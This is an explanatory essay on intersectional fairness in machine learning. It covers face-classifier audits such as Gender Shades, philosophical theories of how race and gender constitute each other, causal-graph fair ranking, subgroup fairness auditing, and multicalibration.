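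A third audit covered a wider range of tasks. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no one had publicly audited before, on pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each subgroup. By October 2019, the largest subgroup gap in gender classification was 0.25 points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon and 19.1 at Clarifai. But in guessing a person's age to within eight years, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits may push companies to fix only the task under scrutiny. They also acknowledged that the lighter-skinned women in their set were on average nine years younger than the darker-skinned men, so some of the apparent difference by skin type and gender could be a difference by age.

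Several companies later withdrew from parts of the business. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019 and left the market in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. That month Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Microsoft also announced that it would retire gender classification from faces in 2023, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a page from the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded. The group no longer distributes the parliamentary photographs, many of which EU data protection law now covers, and planned to release the programs' original outputs instead.

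### Face analysis in 2026

Much recent testing covers general-purpose models that can answer questions about any image. Elobaid (2026) tested four of them on gender classification in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*. On one set of videos, all four were at least 95% accurate overall, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified 94% of women and 99% of men. Elobaid did not break these results for women and men down by skin tone, so they don't show whether the pattern found in 2018 persists.

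Elobaid did combine race and gender for face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. Gemini's accuracy was lowest for Asian women, at 80.1%, and highest for Black women and white men, at 94.5% each. The gender gap changed direction between racial groups, with accuracy 11 points higher for Asian men than for Asian women but 7 points lower for Black men than for Black women. Two of the other models, Gemma and Phi, were least accurate for Indian women. (Elobaid's text lists Asian women as Gemma's lowest group, but the table shows lower accuracy for Indian women, at 64.2% against 69.3%.) Each group had only about 120 samples, so differences of a few points could be chance. Gemini's low result for Asian women is hard to explain that way, and an auditor who checked only Black women because of the 2018 results would have missed it.

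Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, studied models that start from a blank answer and fill in words over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. On a set of faces balanced by race and gender, these models almost never identified race correctly for some groups. Some model families made more gender errors on women, and others made more on men. The race scores should be interpreted cautiously because they measure agreement with the kind of label that Buolamwini and Gebru had considered too unstable to use.

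*CIFA* (2026) proposes an auditing method that combines demographic attributes with the context of an image, then searches for the worst-performing group. On three public face datasets, the method found disparities that a check on demographic groups alone would miss. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points to another source of unequal errors in face verification. Systems usually apply the same similarity cutoff to everybody, even though the typical score between two photographs can differ from group to group.

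### Two readings of the study

Many computer scientists take Gender Shades to show that the programs had seen too few darker-skinned women, and that the remedy is to collect more balanced data and equalise the error rates. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the 2018 result as a failure "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices". The claim about evaluation practices is well supported, since Buolamwini and Gebru measured the imbalance in the test sets directly. The claim about training data is an inference, because they never saw that data, but it is plausible. IBM and Microsoft both stressed better data when they released their improved versions, and the speed of the improvement suggests that darker faces are not inherently hard to classify.

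Other scholars read the study as an inquiry into who builds such systems, who labels the data, and whom the systems are used to watch. Kong asks why the data were unbalanced, and suggests that the low-paid online workers who gather images may think of a white man when asked for a "human face", and that an engineering team with few Black women may not notice the result. These workers have little power to question their instructions, so Kong thinks it would be a mistake to blame their individual bias. Kong offers this as a possible explanation, without evidence of how these three companies assembled their data. In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) ask whether a Black woman whom the police have profiled would care that errors are more equal if she has little chance to contest them.

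Robert Williams, whom the Algorithmic Justice League honoured in its anniversary year, was arrested in front of his family after a face recognition system misidentified him. A more accurate system might have prevented the arrest, but accuracy would not have given him a way to challenge the match. It also does nothing for people who are identified correctly but object to being under surveillance at all.

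Collecting more data can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Raji and colleagues describe how IBM built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photos without the consent of the people in them. A start-up made a deal with the government of Zimbabwe to harvest the faces of millions of citizens. The celebrity set had this problem on a small scale. Its source had far fewer pictures of Black people than of white people, so to balance the sample, a picture of a Black person had to be twice as likely to be included in the test as a picture of a white person.

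Clarifai sold a program that identified celebrities from their faces, and it was 95% accurate on the audit's pictures. Among the people it could name whose ethnicity Raji and colleagues could establish, about 75% were white and 8% were Black. Someone at the company had decided who counted as a celebrity, but the error rate could not reflect that decision because the test included only people the program could name.

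Gender Shades supports both readings. It calls for inclusive test sets and accuracy reports by subgroup, the programme most computer scientists took from it. It also opens with police databases that held at least 117 million Americans, and it states that accountability requires consent and redress, which it sets aside. The two readings differ on what should happen once the error rates are equal. By 2019, the error rates of Microsoft's classifier were almost equal across subgroups, so on the first reading little remained to fix. Microsoft later retired the feature anyway. Raji and colleagues had argued that guessing gender from faces can do harm even when the guess is right, by reinforcing stereotypes and exposing people already at risk.

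## What it means for race and gender to constitute each other

Gender Shades measured how often classifiers misclassified darker-skinned women, but no error rate can show whether race and gender partly make each other what they are. Philosophers who study this claim, called mutual constitution, tend to start from how people treat one another. One of their examples comes from the Nigerian novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie, who was stopped and questioned as she walked into an expensive hotel in her hometown. Adichie explained that people there assume a Nigerian woman who enters a hotel alone is a sex worker, because they think she can't be paying for her own room. They assume a man has legitimate business, so he can walk in freely.

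In *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality*, Bernstein (2020) asks whether Adichie is treated this way because she is Nigerian, because she is a woman, or because she is a Nigerian woman. In the passage Bernstein quotes, Adichie compares herself with a man, which is evidence about the role of gender. She does not compare herself with a foreign woman, so the evidence about the role of nationality is her knowledge of what people assume. Bernstein also describes the episode as a matter of Blackness and womanhood, which is doubtful in a country where almost everyone is Black. Adichie has said that she "became black in America".

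### Bernstein's four options

Black women can wonder how their lives would have gone if they had been men, and many women are not Black, so race and gender are separable both in thought and in fact. Bernstein therefore looks for another sense in which they might be inseparable. The possible senses differ over what happens to a category such as "woman" when it combines with another.

On the destruction view, the original categories do not survive, like eggs in a baked cake. Bernstein rejects this view because it implies that Nigerian women are neither Nigerian nor women. It also makes the hotel episode harder to explain, since being a woman clearly played a part. And we could no longer describe obstacles that women share, only those faced by ever more specific groups.

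On the intact view, the separate categories still exist within the combined one, like the beams in a finished house. But then the episode has too many causes: that Adichie is Nigerian, that she is a woman, and that she is a Nigerian woman. Bernstein thinks a theory can accept the extra causes. It is harder to say what the combined category adds, because if it adds nothing, "Nigerian woman" is only a shorter way of saying "Nigerian and a woman".

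One answer is that the categories interact. A gas leak and a spark together cause an explosion that neither would cause alone. Similarly, the suspicion at the hotel may arise only toward someone who is both a woman and Nigerian. Bernstein accepts that this explains the episode, but many theorists of intersectionality mean something stronger. Angela and Onik'a Gilliam, for instance, wrote that hair in particular "marks 'race' for women". If they are right, gender not only adds to the effects of race but also helps determine which features count as racial.

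This objection shows that interaction fails to capture what the theorists mean, but not that they are right. Bernstein set out to describe the concept as people use it, and for that purpose a poor fit with the literature is a strong reason to reject interaction. Someone who wants to know what happened at the hotel could still reasonably settle for it.

Bernstein favors explanatory unity, in which the combined category explains things that its parts cannot explain separately. She also gives the combination priority over its parts, just as a circle comes before its two semicircles, which are only one arbitrary way of dividing it. Likewise, understanding Black womanhood helps us understand both Blackness and womanhood. Bernstein cites the word "misogynoir", which Moya Bailey coined for the specific misogyny that popular culture directs at Black women. One advantage is that nobody has to decide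 whether race or gender is more fundamental. Bernstein adds that the most specific category is not always the most explanatory, so priority goes to the combinations that match real divisions in society, however many attributes they contain.

### The case for keeping single categories

Lawford-Smith and Phelan (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, argue that the combination cannot be prior to its parts. If the oppression of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, we cannot work out the whole from its parts or the parts from the whole. Even if we knew everything about how Black women are treated, we would not know which parts of that treatment white women also face.

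Bernstein might reply that we learn what womanhood is by pooling what we know about Black women, working-class women and every other combination. Lawford-Smith and Phelan answer that most of this information would also go into "Black people" and "working-class people", so the categories would largely overlap. To pick out only the information about being a woman, we would already need to know what being a woman is. This is a strong argument against explaining single categories entirely through combinations, but Bernstein claims only that combinations partly explain them, which leaves room for some independent understanding of each.

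Lawford-Smith and Phelan also treat "more than the sum of its parts" as an empirical question whose answer can vary by case. They accept Angela Davis's example of the myth of the enslaved Black woman as a "matriarch", which people later used to portray Black women as robbing Black men of their place at the head of the family. That stereotype would be hard to predict from general knowledge of racism and sexism. But they classify one of Crenshaw's examples as a plain sum. In that example, racism made Black families poor, so Black women had to work outside the home, which kept them from meeting a norm of delicate femininity.

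The second classification is questionable. Lawford-Smith and Phelan themselves write that the poverty "interacts with sexism". Because of the norm, going out to work counted against these women's femininity, and poverty led more of them to break the norm. A statistician could well call that an interaction, though whether it is one would depend on the scale, as it did for the face classifiers. Lawford-Smith and Phelan concede that it is unclear what evidence would distinguish a sum from something more, and they do not report how often each occurs.

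Lawford-Smith and Phelan's case for single-axis explanation does not depend on that count. They argue that racism, sexism and class oppression arose from different events and work through different institutions, so people need to be able to distinguish them. A law that protected only combinations of attributes would leave a middle-class white woman with no claim for sex discrimination. And if Black women sometimes suffer the same discrimination as white women, as Crenshaw held, they too have an interest in a movement against sexism as such. Lawford-Smith and Phelan conclude that feminism should at most be intersectional in addition to being single-axis.

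### Systems that coincide

Bernstein's options concern categories of people. Dembroff, in *Intersection Is Not Identity, or How to Distinguish Overlapping Systems of Injustice*, discusses the systems behind those categories, such as patriarchy and white supremacy, and denies that these systems interact. Two things can interact only if each has its own causal pathway, so that someone could in principle change one without changing the other. Dembroff argues that these systems have no separate pathways, because ideas about gender already contain ideas about race.

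One of Dembroff's examples is Caster Semenya, a South African runner with naturally high testosterone. Sportswriters called her "breathtakingly butch" and questioned whether she was a woman, and Dembroff argues that they were judging her against white ideals of the female body. On this account, the standard of womanhood was itself racial, so race was not a separate penalty added to it. By the same reasoning, the assumption at Adichie's hotel would be a single idea about Nigerian women rather than separate ideas about Nigerians and about women.

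The philosopher Sally Haslanger has concluded from this overlap that patriarchy does not exist as a system of its own. Dembroff disagrees and points to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The same lines make both images, but the images are distinct and explain different things, so if a child looks at the drawing and shouts "Quack!", the duck image explains why.

Dembroff applies this to mass incarceration in the United States. One might look at ideas of manhood to explain why prison affects men more than women, and at the history of prisons as a weapon of racial violence to explain why it affects Black people more than white people. Explaining why it affects Black men most requires an account of how the two coincide. All three explanations can be true of the same prisoners, so which is most useful depends on the question.

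Dembroff's examples make a good case that ideals of womanhood often have racial content, but they cannot establish the much broader claim that the regulation of gender is never separate from the regulation of race. Dembroff also allows that a society could have patriarchy without white supremacy, or the reverse, which seems to be the separability that interaction requires. The likely answer is that the two can exist separately in some societies and still be inseparable in others, just as one can draw a duck that doesn't look like a rabbit but cannot erase the duck from the duck-rabbit drawing and keep the rabbit. One would have to check case by case whether real institutions are like the drawing.

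### What scholars mean by mutual constitution

Theorists disagree about whether mutual constitution occurs and about what the term means. Ken and Helmuth (2021), in *Not additive, not defined*, searched 37 women's studies journals and found 379 articles that mentioned both intersectionality and mutual constitution. Only 33 defined mutual constitution. Scholars applied the term to race, class and gender but described these in 138 different ways, including as categories, systems, struggles and identities. Some equated mutual constitution with intersectionality, and a few contrasted the two. The scholars widely agreed only that race, class and gender do not simply add up, and that nobody should rank them or treat them as separate.

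Ken and Helmuth found that social scientists mostly asserted mutual constitution, while historians were more likely to demonstrate it. Their best example is Tomomi Kinukawa's study of Maria Sibylla Merian, an artist who travelled to the Dutch colony of Surinam in 1699 to study its insects and plants. Merian relied on the knowledge and labour of indigenous people and enslaved Africans, then sold the results to European readers as her own discoveries. Kinukawa argued that curiosity about nature came to count as a white trait, that this entitled white people to own knowledge of nature, and that owning it helped define them as white.

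Ken and Helmuth drew a tentative definition from this case. Sets of practices constitute each other if "they only exist because they enable each other" and people carry them out together. The definition works best when applied to something specific. Whiteness in general did not depend on Merian's book, but a particular form might have depended on books like hers. Ken and Helmuth recommend that social scientists study practices at this level and show influence in both directions. They add that testing whether one system depends on another is much easier than testing whether the two constitute each other.

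### Turning intersectional claims into causal graphs

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make intersectional claims testable by drawing causal graphs. In such a graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop the method.

*Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory* (2016), by the philosophers Liam Kofi Bright, Daniel Malinsky and Morgan Thompson, responds to social scientists who had struggled to derive testable predictions from intersectional writing. It interprets some typical intersectional claims as claims about cause and effect. In a simple version, race and gender each affect an outcome such as income, and the intersectional claim is about how the two effects combine. For example, the effect of gender might be larger for Black people than for white people,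 or a causal process might operate only for people with a certain combination of attributes.

Data can count against either claim. At Adichie's hotel, researchers could send in Nigerian and foreign men and women, each alone and similarly dressed, and record whom the staff stopped. If the staff stopped only Nigerian women, there would be an interaction. If they stopped foreign women as often as Nigerian women, nationality would not explain the treatment. But the researchers would be taking both categories as given, as they do in a subgroup table, so the experiment could not show whether being Nigerian helps to define what a respectable woman is in that setting.

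Most methods for fair ranking still look at protected attributes one at a time, according to *A Tutorial On Intersectionality in Fair Rankings* (2025). In *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020) instead ask what a person's record would look like if that person belonged to a different intersectional subgroup. They use causal graphs to correct ranked lists, such as lists of job applicants, and their equations have a term for each attribute and another for the interaction of each pair.

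The analyst first draws a graph and estimates the strength of each arrow from data. The analyst then recalculates everyone's score as if they all belonged to one reference subgroup, usually the most disadvantaged, and ranks people by the new scores. If the graph is correct and there is enough data to estimate it, the chance of reaching any given rank no longer depends on race or gender, except through differences the analyst has chosen to allow.

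That choice concerns variables that lie between an attribute and the outcome. For example, Yang and colleagues re-ranked 4,162 people by their scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, putting the lowest scores first as if to decide whom to release or support. White men made up about 25% of the people but 33% to 38% of those near the top. An analyst who considers prior arrests a legitimate basis for decisions leaves them unchanged, while one who thinks they reflect discrimination adjusts them too. When Yang and colleagues adjusted the arrests, the first 500 places all went to Black people, though selection became close to proportional further down the list. Which version is fair depends on how one judges the arrests, so it cannot be determined from data.

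### The objection from constitution

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such graphs misrepresent what a social group is. They start from a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study but only 35% of the women. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into, and it disappeared within departments. In Pearl's graph, one path leads directly from sex to admission and another goes through choice of department. Pearl treats the direct effect as discrimination and isolates it by holding the department fixed and changing only the applicant's sex.

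This procedure assumes modularity, which means that we can change the mechanism behind each arrow without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption on religion. Suppose a graph shows "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible. Under modularity, we could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics and still treat "Catholic" as the same category, with the same effects. But these beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, so they constitute it, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule. Unlike causes, which come before their effects, the atoms make the molecule what it is at the same moment.

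Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social status works in the same way. They write that mathematics is "a male-y thing" in our society. On their view, more men applying to mathematics departments is part of what being a man or a woman means here. Asking how a department would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied means imagining a society where the category has changed, so the answer may reveal little about discrimination in ours.

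They support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would pass a special law against it. If society also steered such people away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it, rejecting them would be discrimination in the familiar sense. So sex cannot be just a bodily trait that happens to have effects, because those supposed effects are what make it a category that needs protection.

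Pearl has answered earlier critics of modularity by saying that a model can describe an intervention that is physically impossible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the obstacle is conceptual, not practical. A water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water, and we cannot assume that what is left will behave like water.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument has two weaknesses. First, they give no rule for deciding which features constitute a category and which are ordinary effects, and they leave open whether papal infallibility constitutes Catholicism. Second, a pattern can help define a category for society as a whole and still have causes in one person's life. A teacher who tells a girl that mathematics is for boys may well cause her to apply elsewhere. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recognise this difference of level and accept that one can describe a job candidate to an employer as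 a Catholic who never goes to Mass, but they deny that the employer's reaction would isolate the effect of being Catholic.

### One graph under both views

Yang and colleagues invented a moving company that can serve as a test of the two views. The company scores job applicants, partly on how much they can lift. In one version, the arrows have these strengths:

- Women's lifting ability is 1 point lower than men's on average, and Black applicants' is 0.1 points higher than white applicants'.
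- Each point of lifting ability adds 0.8 to the score.
- The company also takes 0.12 off the score for being a woman and 0.08 for being Black.

On the causal view, race affects the score in two ways. The penalty takes away 0.08, while extra lifting ability adds 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The two cancel exactly, so an auditor who compared average scores would find no racial gap among men or among women. The graph reveals the penalty. Correcting for it gives the following averages, measured from the original average for white men, with Black women as the reference subgroup:

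| Average score | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Corrected, lifting ability left alone | −0.20 | −0.12 | −1.00 | −0.92 |
| Corrected, lifting ability adjusted too | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.92 |

If lifting ability is a fair basis for hiring movers, the second row is the right one. Black applicants move slightly ahead of white applicants of the same gender, because they can lift more and are no longer penalized. If the analyst thinks the differences in lifting ability are themselves unjust, the third row removes them as well.

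Race and gender do not interact in these figures, since each changes the score by the same amount whatever the other is. To add an interaction, suppose the company takes a further 0.10 off the scores of Black women only. Their original average would then be −1.02, and the extra term in Yang and colleagues' equations would capture the difference. Causal graphs handle this kind of intersectional claim well.

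On the constitutive view, the first problem is the arrow from race to lifting ability. Yang and colleagues suggest that Black applicants in this imaginary case might have more experience of similar jobs. Suppose they have it because employers have long steered Black workers towards heavy labour. That steering may be part of what being Black means in this labour market, and the penalty of 0.08 may reflect the same idea about which work suits whom. If the steering ended, the penalty might shrink or disappear. In the causal model, it would stay at 0.08, because the two arrows represent separate mechanisms.

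The objection is weaker for the arrow from gender to lifting ability. Average differences in strength between men and women have a bodily cause, and it is harder to claim the same about differences in how often they choose a mathematics department. But training and past jobs also build strength, and employers may offer these to women less often.

Mutual constitution is a problem for a causal graph with separate nodes for race and gender, because the graph assumes that an applicant's gender can change while the meaning of their race stays the same. If employers picture a man when they think of a strong Black worker, being Black means something different for a woman who applies. An interaction term can record that her score differs from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict, but it cannot represent the possibility that "Black" is a different attribute for her than for a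 male applicant.

Yang and colleagues have a partial defence. They describe the strengths of the arrows as effects of structural oppression, so they do not think that skin or chromosomes lower anyone's score. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could accept that description and still object, because the calculation depends on modularity however the arrows are described. The figure of 0.08 would still be useful to an applicant, since it estimates how much this company currently marks down a Black applicant compared with a white applicant of the same gender who can lift the same weight. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a society where race worked differently.

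### Whether to start from single attributes or combinations

Apart from Yang and colleagues, these writers do not explain how to choose groups for an audit, so the implications of their theories for measurement must be inferred. If race and gender merely interact, an auditor can start with single attributes and add combinations where the results differ from what the separate effects predict. On the destruction view, only the combinations would be meaningful, and a rate for all women would average unrelated groups.

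Bernstein's theory also suggests starting from combinations and using them to understand the single categories. This order suits data collection, because an auditor can calculate marginal rates from subgroup rates but not the reverse. Lawford-Smith and Phelan's point that nobody can recover the parts from the whole therefore holds for explanations but not for rates. The auditor still needs the category "women" to know which subgroups to pool. Bernstein's theory does not support testing every possible combination, since she denies that the most specific category is always the most explanatory.

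Lawford-Smith and Phelan's position implies that an auditor should report results for single attributes, whatever the results for combinations. Dembroff's position implies that the choice depends on the question, so a study of why prison affects men more than women could properly start from gender alone. Ken and Helmuth's advice would shift attention from both kinds of group to a specific practice, such as how a company decides who looks suited to heavy work.

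Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that an auditor needs an account of what makes race or sex the category it is before deciding which differences to adjust for. This favours caution about adjusting, because a comparison of unadjusted scores does not assume that race would stay the same if its consequences changed. But an auditor who never adjusted would miss the penalty at the imaginary moving company, where the unadjusted averages for Black and white applicants are equal and the penalty appears only when comparing people who can lift the same weight.

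## Searching for unfairly treated subgroups with an algorithm

An auditor working by hand has to decide in advance which groups to compare. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) proposed an algorithm that searches a very long list of groups for the one a model treats most unfairly. Their opening example is a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, like the one that chose 200 of the 400 applicants in the first table above.

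### A gap multiplied by the size of the group

For each group on the list, Kearns and colleagues take the gap between the group's selection rate and the rate for everybody, and multiply it by the group's share of the population. A model is fair if the result stays at or below a chosen threshold, γ (gamma), for every group:

share of the population in the group × |overall rate − group's rate| ≤ γ

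Black women were 25% of the 400 applicants. The model selected none of them, compared with 50% of applicants overall, so multiplying their share of applicants by the gap in selection rates gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The same calculation gives zero for women as a whole. Since 0.125 of 400 is 50, the model selected 50 fewer Black women than it would have at the overall rate.

A second version compares false positive rates, so it includes only people whose true outcome is negative. The share becomes the fraction of the population that is both in the group and truly negative.

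Weighting by size is useful because rates measured on small groups are unreliable. If a group's true selection rate is 50%, the rate measured on 25 of its members will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, while the rate measured on 2,500 will be off by about one. Without the weighting, an audit of thousands of groups would mostly pick up noise from the smallest ones. The weighted figure is easier to estimate because it is a proportion of the whole sample. To estimate it for all 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations of *d* attributes, an auditor needs a sample that grows only in proportion to *d*.

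However, the weighting can allow large disparities against small subgroups to pass. Ten binary attributes give 1,024 combinations, so the average subgroup is about 0.1% of the population. If a model accepts half of all applicants but nobody from such a subgroup, the weighted difference is only 0.0005, which would pass at a threshold of 0.01. Some critics consider this morally unacceptable.

The list also can't contain every possible set of people. Any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, so no such model could satisfy a definition that counted that set as a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the list to groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. One kind of rule is a conjunction, such as "Black and female and over 40". Another is a linear threshold, which gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values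 and includes everyone above a cutoff.

### Why the search is hard

Checking one group takes a single calculation, but there may be too many groups to check one by one. Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than 200 trillion conjunctions.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially the same problem as predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. Someone who knows only the race or only the sex of one of the 400 applicants can guess the decision no better than a coin toss. But the rule "rejected if a Black woman, otherwise selected" is right for 75% of them, and the group it singles out is one the model treats unfairly. Learning theorists call this problem weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats chance whenever a good enough one exists, without assuming that any rule is perfect.

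Under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, no algorithm can complete the audit in a reasonable time on every dataset, even for subgroups defined by conjunctions or linear thresholds. In practice, however, common methods such as logistic regression often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. If one of these methods can learn to predict a model's decisions on a particular dataset, it can also audit the model on that dataset.

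### A game between two programs

To train a fair model as well as check one, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, the Learner and the Auditor. In the version they used for experiments, it goes as follows:

1. The Learner trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible, without regard to fairness.
2. The Auditor looks at the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far and finds the group with the largest weighted gap.
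3. If that gap is above γ, the Learner has to pay a penalty for it. For a group with too many false positives, each further false positive on a member costs more, and each one on a non-member costs less.
4. The Learner trains a new classifier that keeps the total of errors and penalties as low as possible, and the Auditor searches again.

One program's gain is the other's loss, so the game has an equilibrium at which neither can do better by changing its strategy. At that point, the Learner's model is approximately the most accurate one that meets the fairness limit.

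The final model consists of all the classifiers and picks one at random for each new person. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over these random picks. Two identical applicants can receive different decisions, which a lender might find hard to explain to the one it refused.

Kearns and colleagues proved that another version of the game gets close to equilibrium in a manageable number of rounds, as long as both programs solve their learning problem perfectly each time. No known method can do that, so the experiments used linear regression instead. The experiments also used a simpler form of the game, fictitious play, for which mathematicians have proved convergence only in the limit.

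### What happened on real data

The main test used a dataset called Communities and Crime, in which each record is a US community. The model had to predict which of 1,994 communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The 18 protected attributes were mostly racial statistics, such as the percentage of Black residents and the average income of each racial group. A "group" here is therefore a set of places with a similar make-up, rather than a set of people like the Black women in the opening example.

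A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), reported that the most accurate classifier got 12% of the communities wrong and had a weighted gap of 0.026. The game reduced the gap to below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16%. For a group whose low-crime communities make up 10% of the data, the difference in false positive rates would fall from 26 percentage points to less than 5. In the original experiment, removing the gap entirely had raised the error rate to about 21%, still below the 30% from always predicting low crime.

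The Auditor relies on an imperfect method, so it can miss an unfairly treated group, and a model may look fairer than it is. To check for this, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and tested 400 groups one by one. At first, communities with many white and few Black residents were more likely to be wrongly labelled high-crime. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 13 it had switched back. The swings then shrank, and after 1,301 rounds the largest weighted gap had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028. This is good evidence that the game works with two attributes, but not that the Auditor finds the worst-treated group when there are 18.

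The follow-up paper also asked whether all this is necessary, or whether making a model fair to marginal groups also makes it fair to subgroups. The answer varied across four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Effect of marginal training on subgroup unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | Reduced it, but less than the game did |
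| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | Reduced it about as much as the game did |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 3 | Reduced it, but much less than the game did |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | No consistent effect |

On the Student data, the game eliminated subgroup unfairness with a 2% increase in error. Under marginal training, the weighted gap never fell below 0.002, and error rose by more than 3%. So fairness gerrymandering can arise by accident in ordinary training. But on the Adult data, the game had still not converged after about 180,000 rounds. All of these results were also measured on the training data. The Student data covers only 396 students, so a model that is perfectly fair to them might not be fair to other students.

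### Multicalibration

At about the same time, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) made a similar proposal for models that predict probabilities, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They worried that a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low score. If that score is right on average, the model is calibrated for the community but still harms the members who would repay.

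A model is multicalibrated on a list of groups if it is calibrated on every group, meaning that each score is close to the true success rate of the group members who receive it. The definition exempts a small fraction of each group because some scores will apply to too few people for calibration to be checked.

The list consists of what Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call computationally identifiable groups. A group qualifies if a program of limited size can tell from a person's data whether they belong to it. Examples are groups defined by any combination of four attributes, or people who give the same answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions. A random selection of people doesn't qualify, because it can only be described by listing its members. The program does not have to use a protected attribute, so "members of this community who have never missed a rent payment" could be on the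 list. Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, define groups by protected attributes only.

The algorithm starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5. It then looks for a group whose members with a particular score have a different true rate, moves their scores by the difference, and repeats until it finds no more. In the earlier calibration example, the true success rate was 80% for Black men and white women and 20% for the other two subgroups. If the list contains the four marginal groups and Black men, only Black men fail at first:

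| Members checked | Their true rate | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting scores) | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black men with a score of 0.5 | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black people with a score of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | **0.2** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Men with a score of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.2** | 0.5 |
| Women with a score of 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.8** |

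Black women were not on the list, but once Black men had a new score, Black women were the only Black people who still had a score of 0.5. The algorithm corrected the other two subgroups in the same way.

Each correction brings the scores closer to the true rates by at least a minimum amount, so the process has to end. This is also why a developer can make any existing model multicalibrated with at most a small loss of accuracy, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved. They also proved that a large change to the model's scores makes it more accurate. However, the search for a miscalibrated group is as hard in the worst case as the Auditor's search, and for the same reason.

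In practice nobody knows the true rates, so the algorithm has to estimate them from a sample of outcomes. It also uses earlier results to choose what to check next, which makes it easy to mistake chance patterns in the sample for real ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with techniques from data privacy research, releasing a new estimate only when the current score is clearly off.

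The two proposals also differ over what counts as unfair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its dry days had much worse forecasts than the other city's dry days. The mayor is right, but nothing known in advance distinguished the dry days from the wet ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination.

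This is convincing for weather, which does not depend on how anyone has treated the two cities. But repayment rates can reflect past discrimination, which may have left people with low incomes, and a multicalibrated model would accurately reproduce that effect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this. They aim to prevent only the discrimination that a model adds to any already in its data, and they accept that some situations call for preferential treatment.

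### Fixing one attribute can worsen another

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested how reducing bias on one protected attribute affects bias on another that the developer has left out. They used five datasets on income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use, each with two protected attributes. They applied each of eleven methods to one attribute and measured fairness on the other, in 120 combinations of dataset, attribute, type of model and fairness measure.

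On average, fairness on the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of these tests, and for the worst method in 88.3%. A method with no real effect on the other attribute would appear to make it worse about half the time, so the average is only slightly above what chance would produce. The deterioration was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of tests, which is stronger evidence of a real effect.

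Reject option classification, one of the three worst methods, shows how this can happen. It changes decisions close to the cutoff in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. Suppose a developer uses it to help women. White women and non-white men are often near the cutoff, because each group has one advantage and one disadvantage. The method then gives white women more favourable decisions and non-white men fewer, which widens the gap by race.

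Chen and colleagues also found that the damage was more common where the two attributes were less positively correlated. This makes sense because when the same people are disadvantaged on both attributes, helping them on one would also help them on the other. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from only five datasets, two of them very similar, and the correlations ranged only from −0.07 to 0.10.

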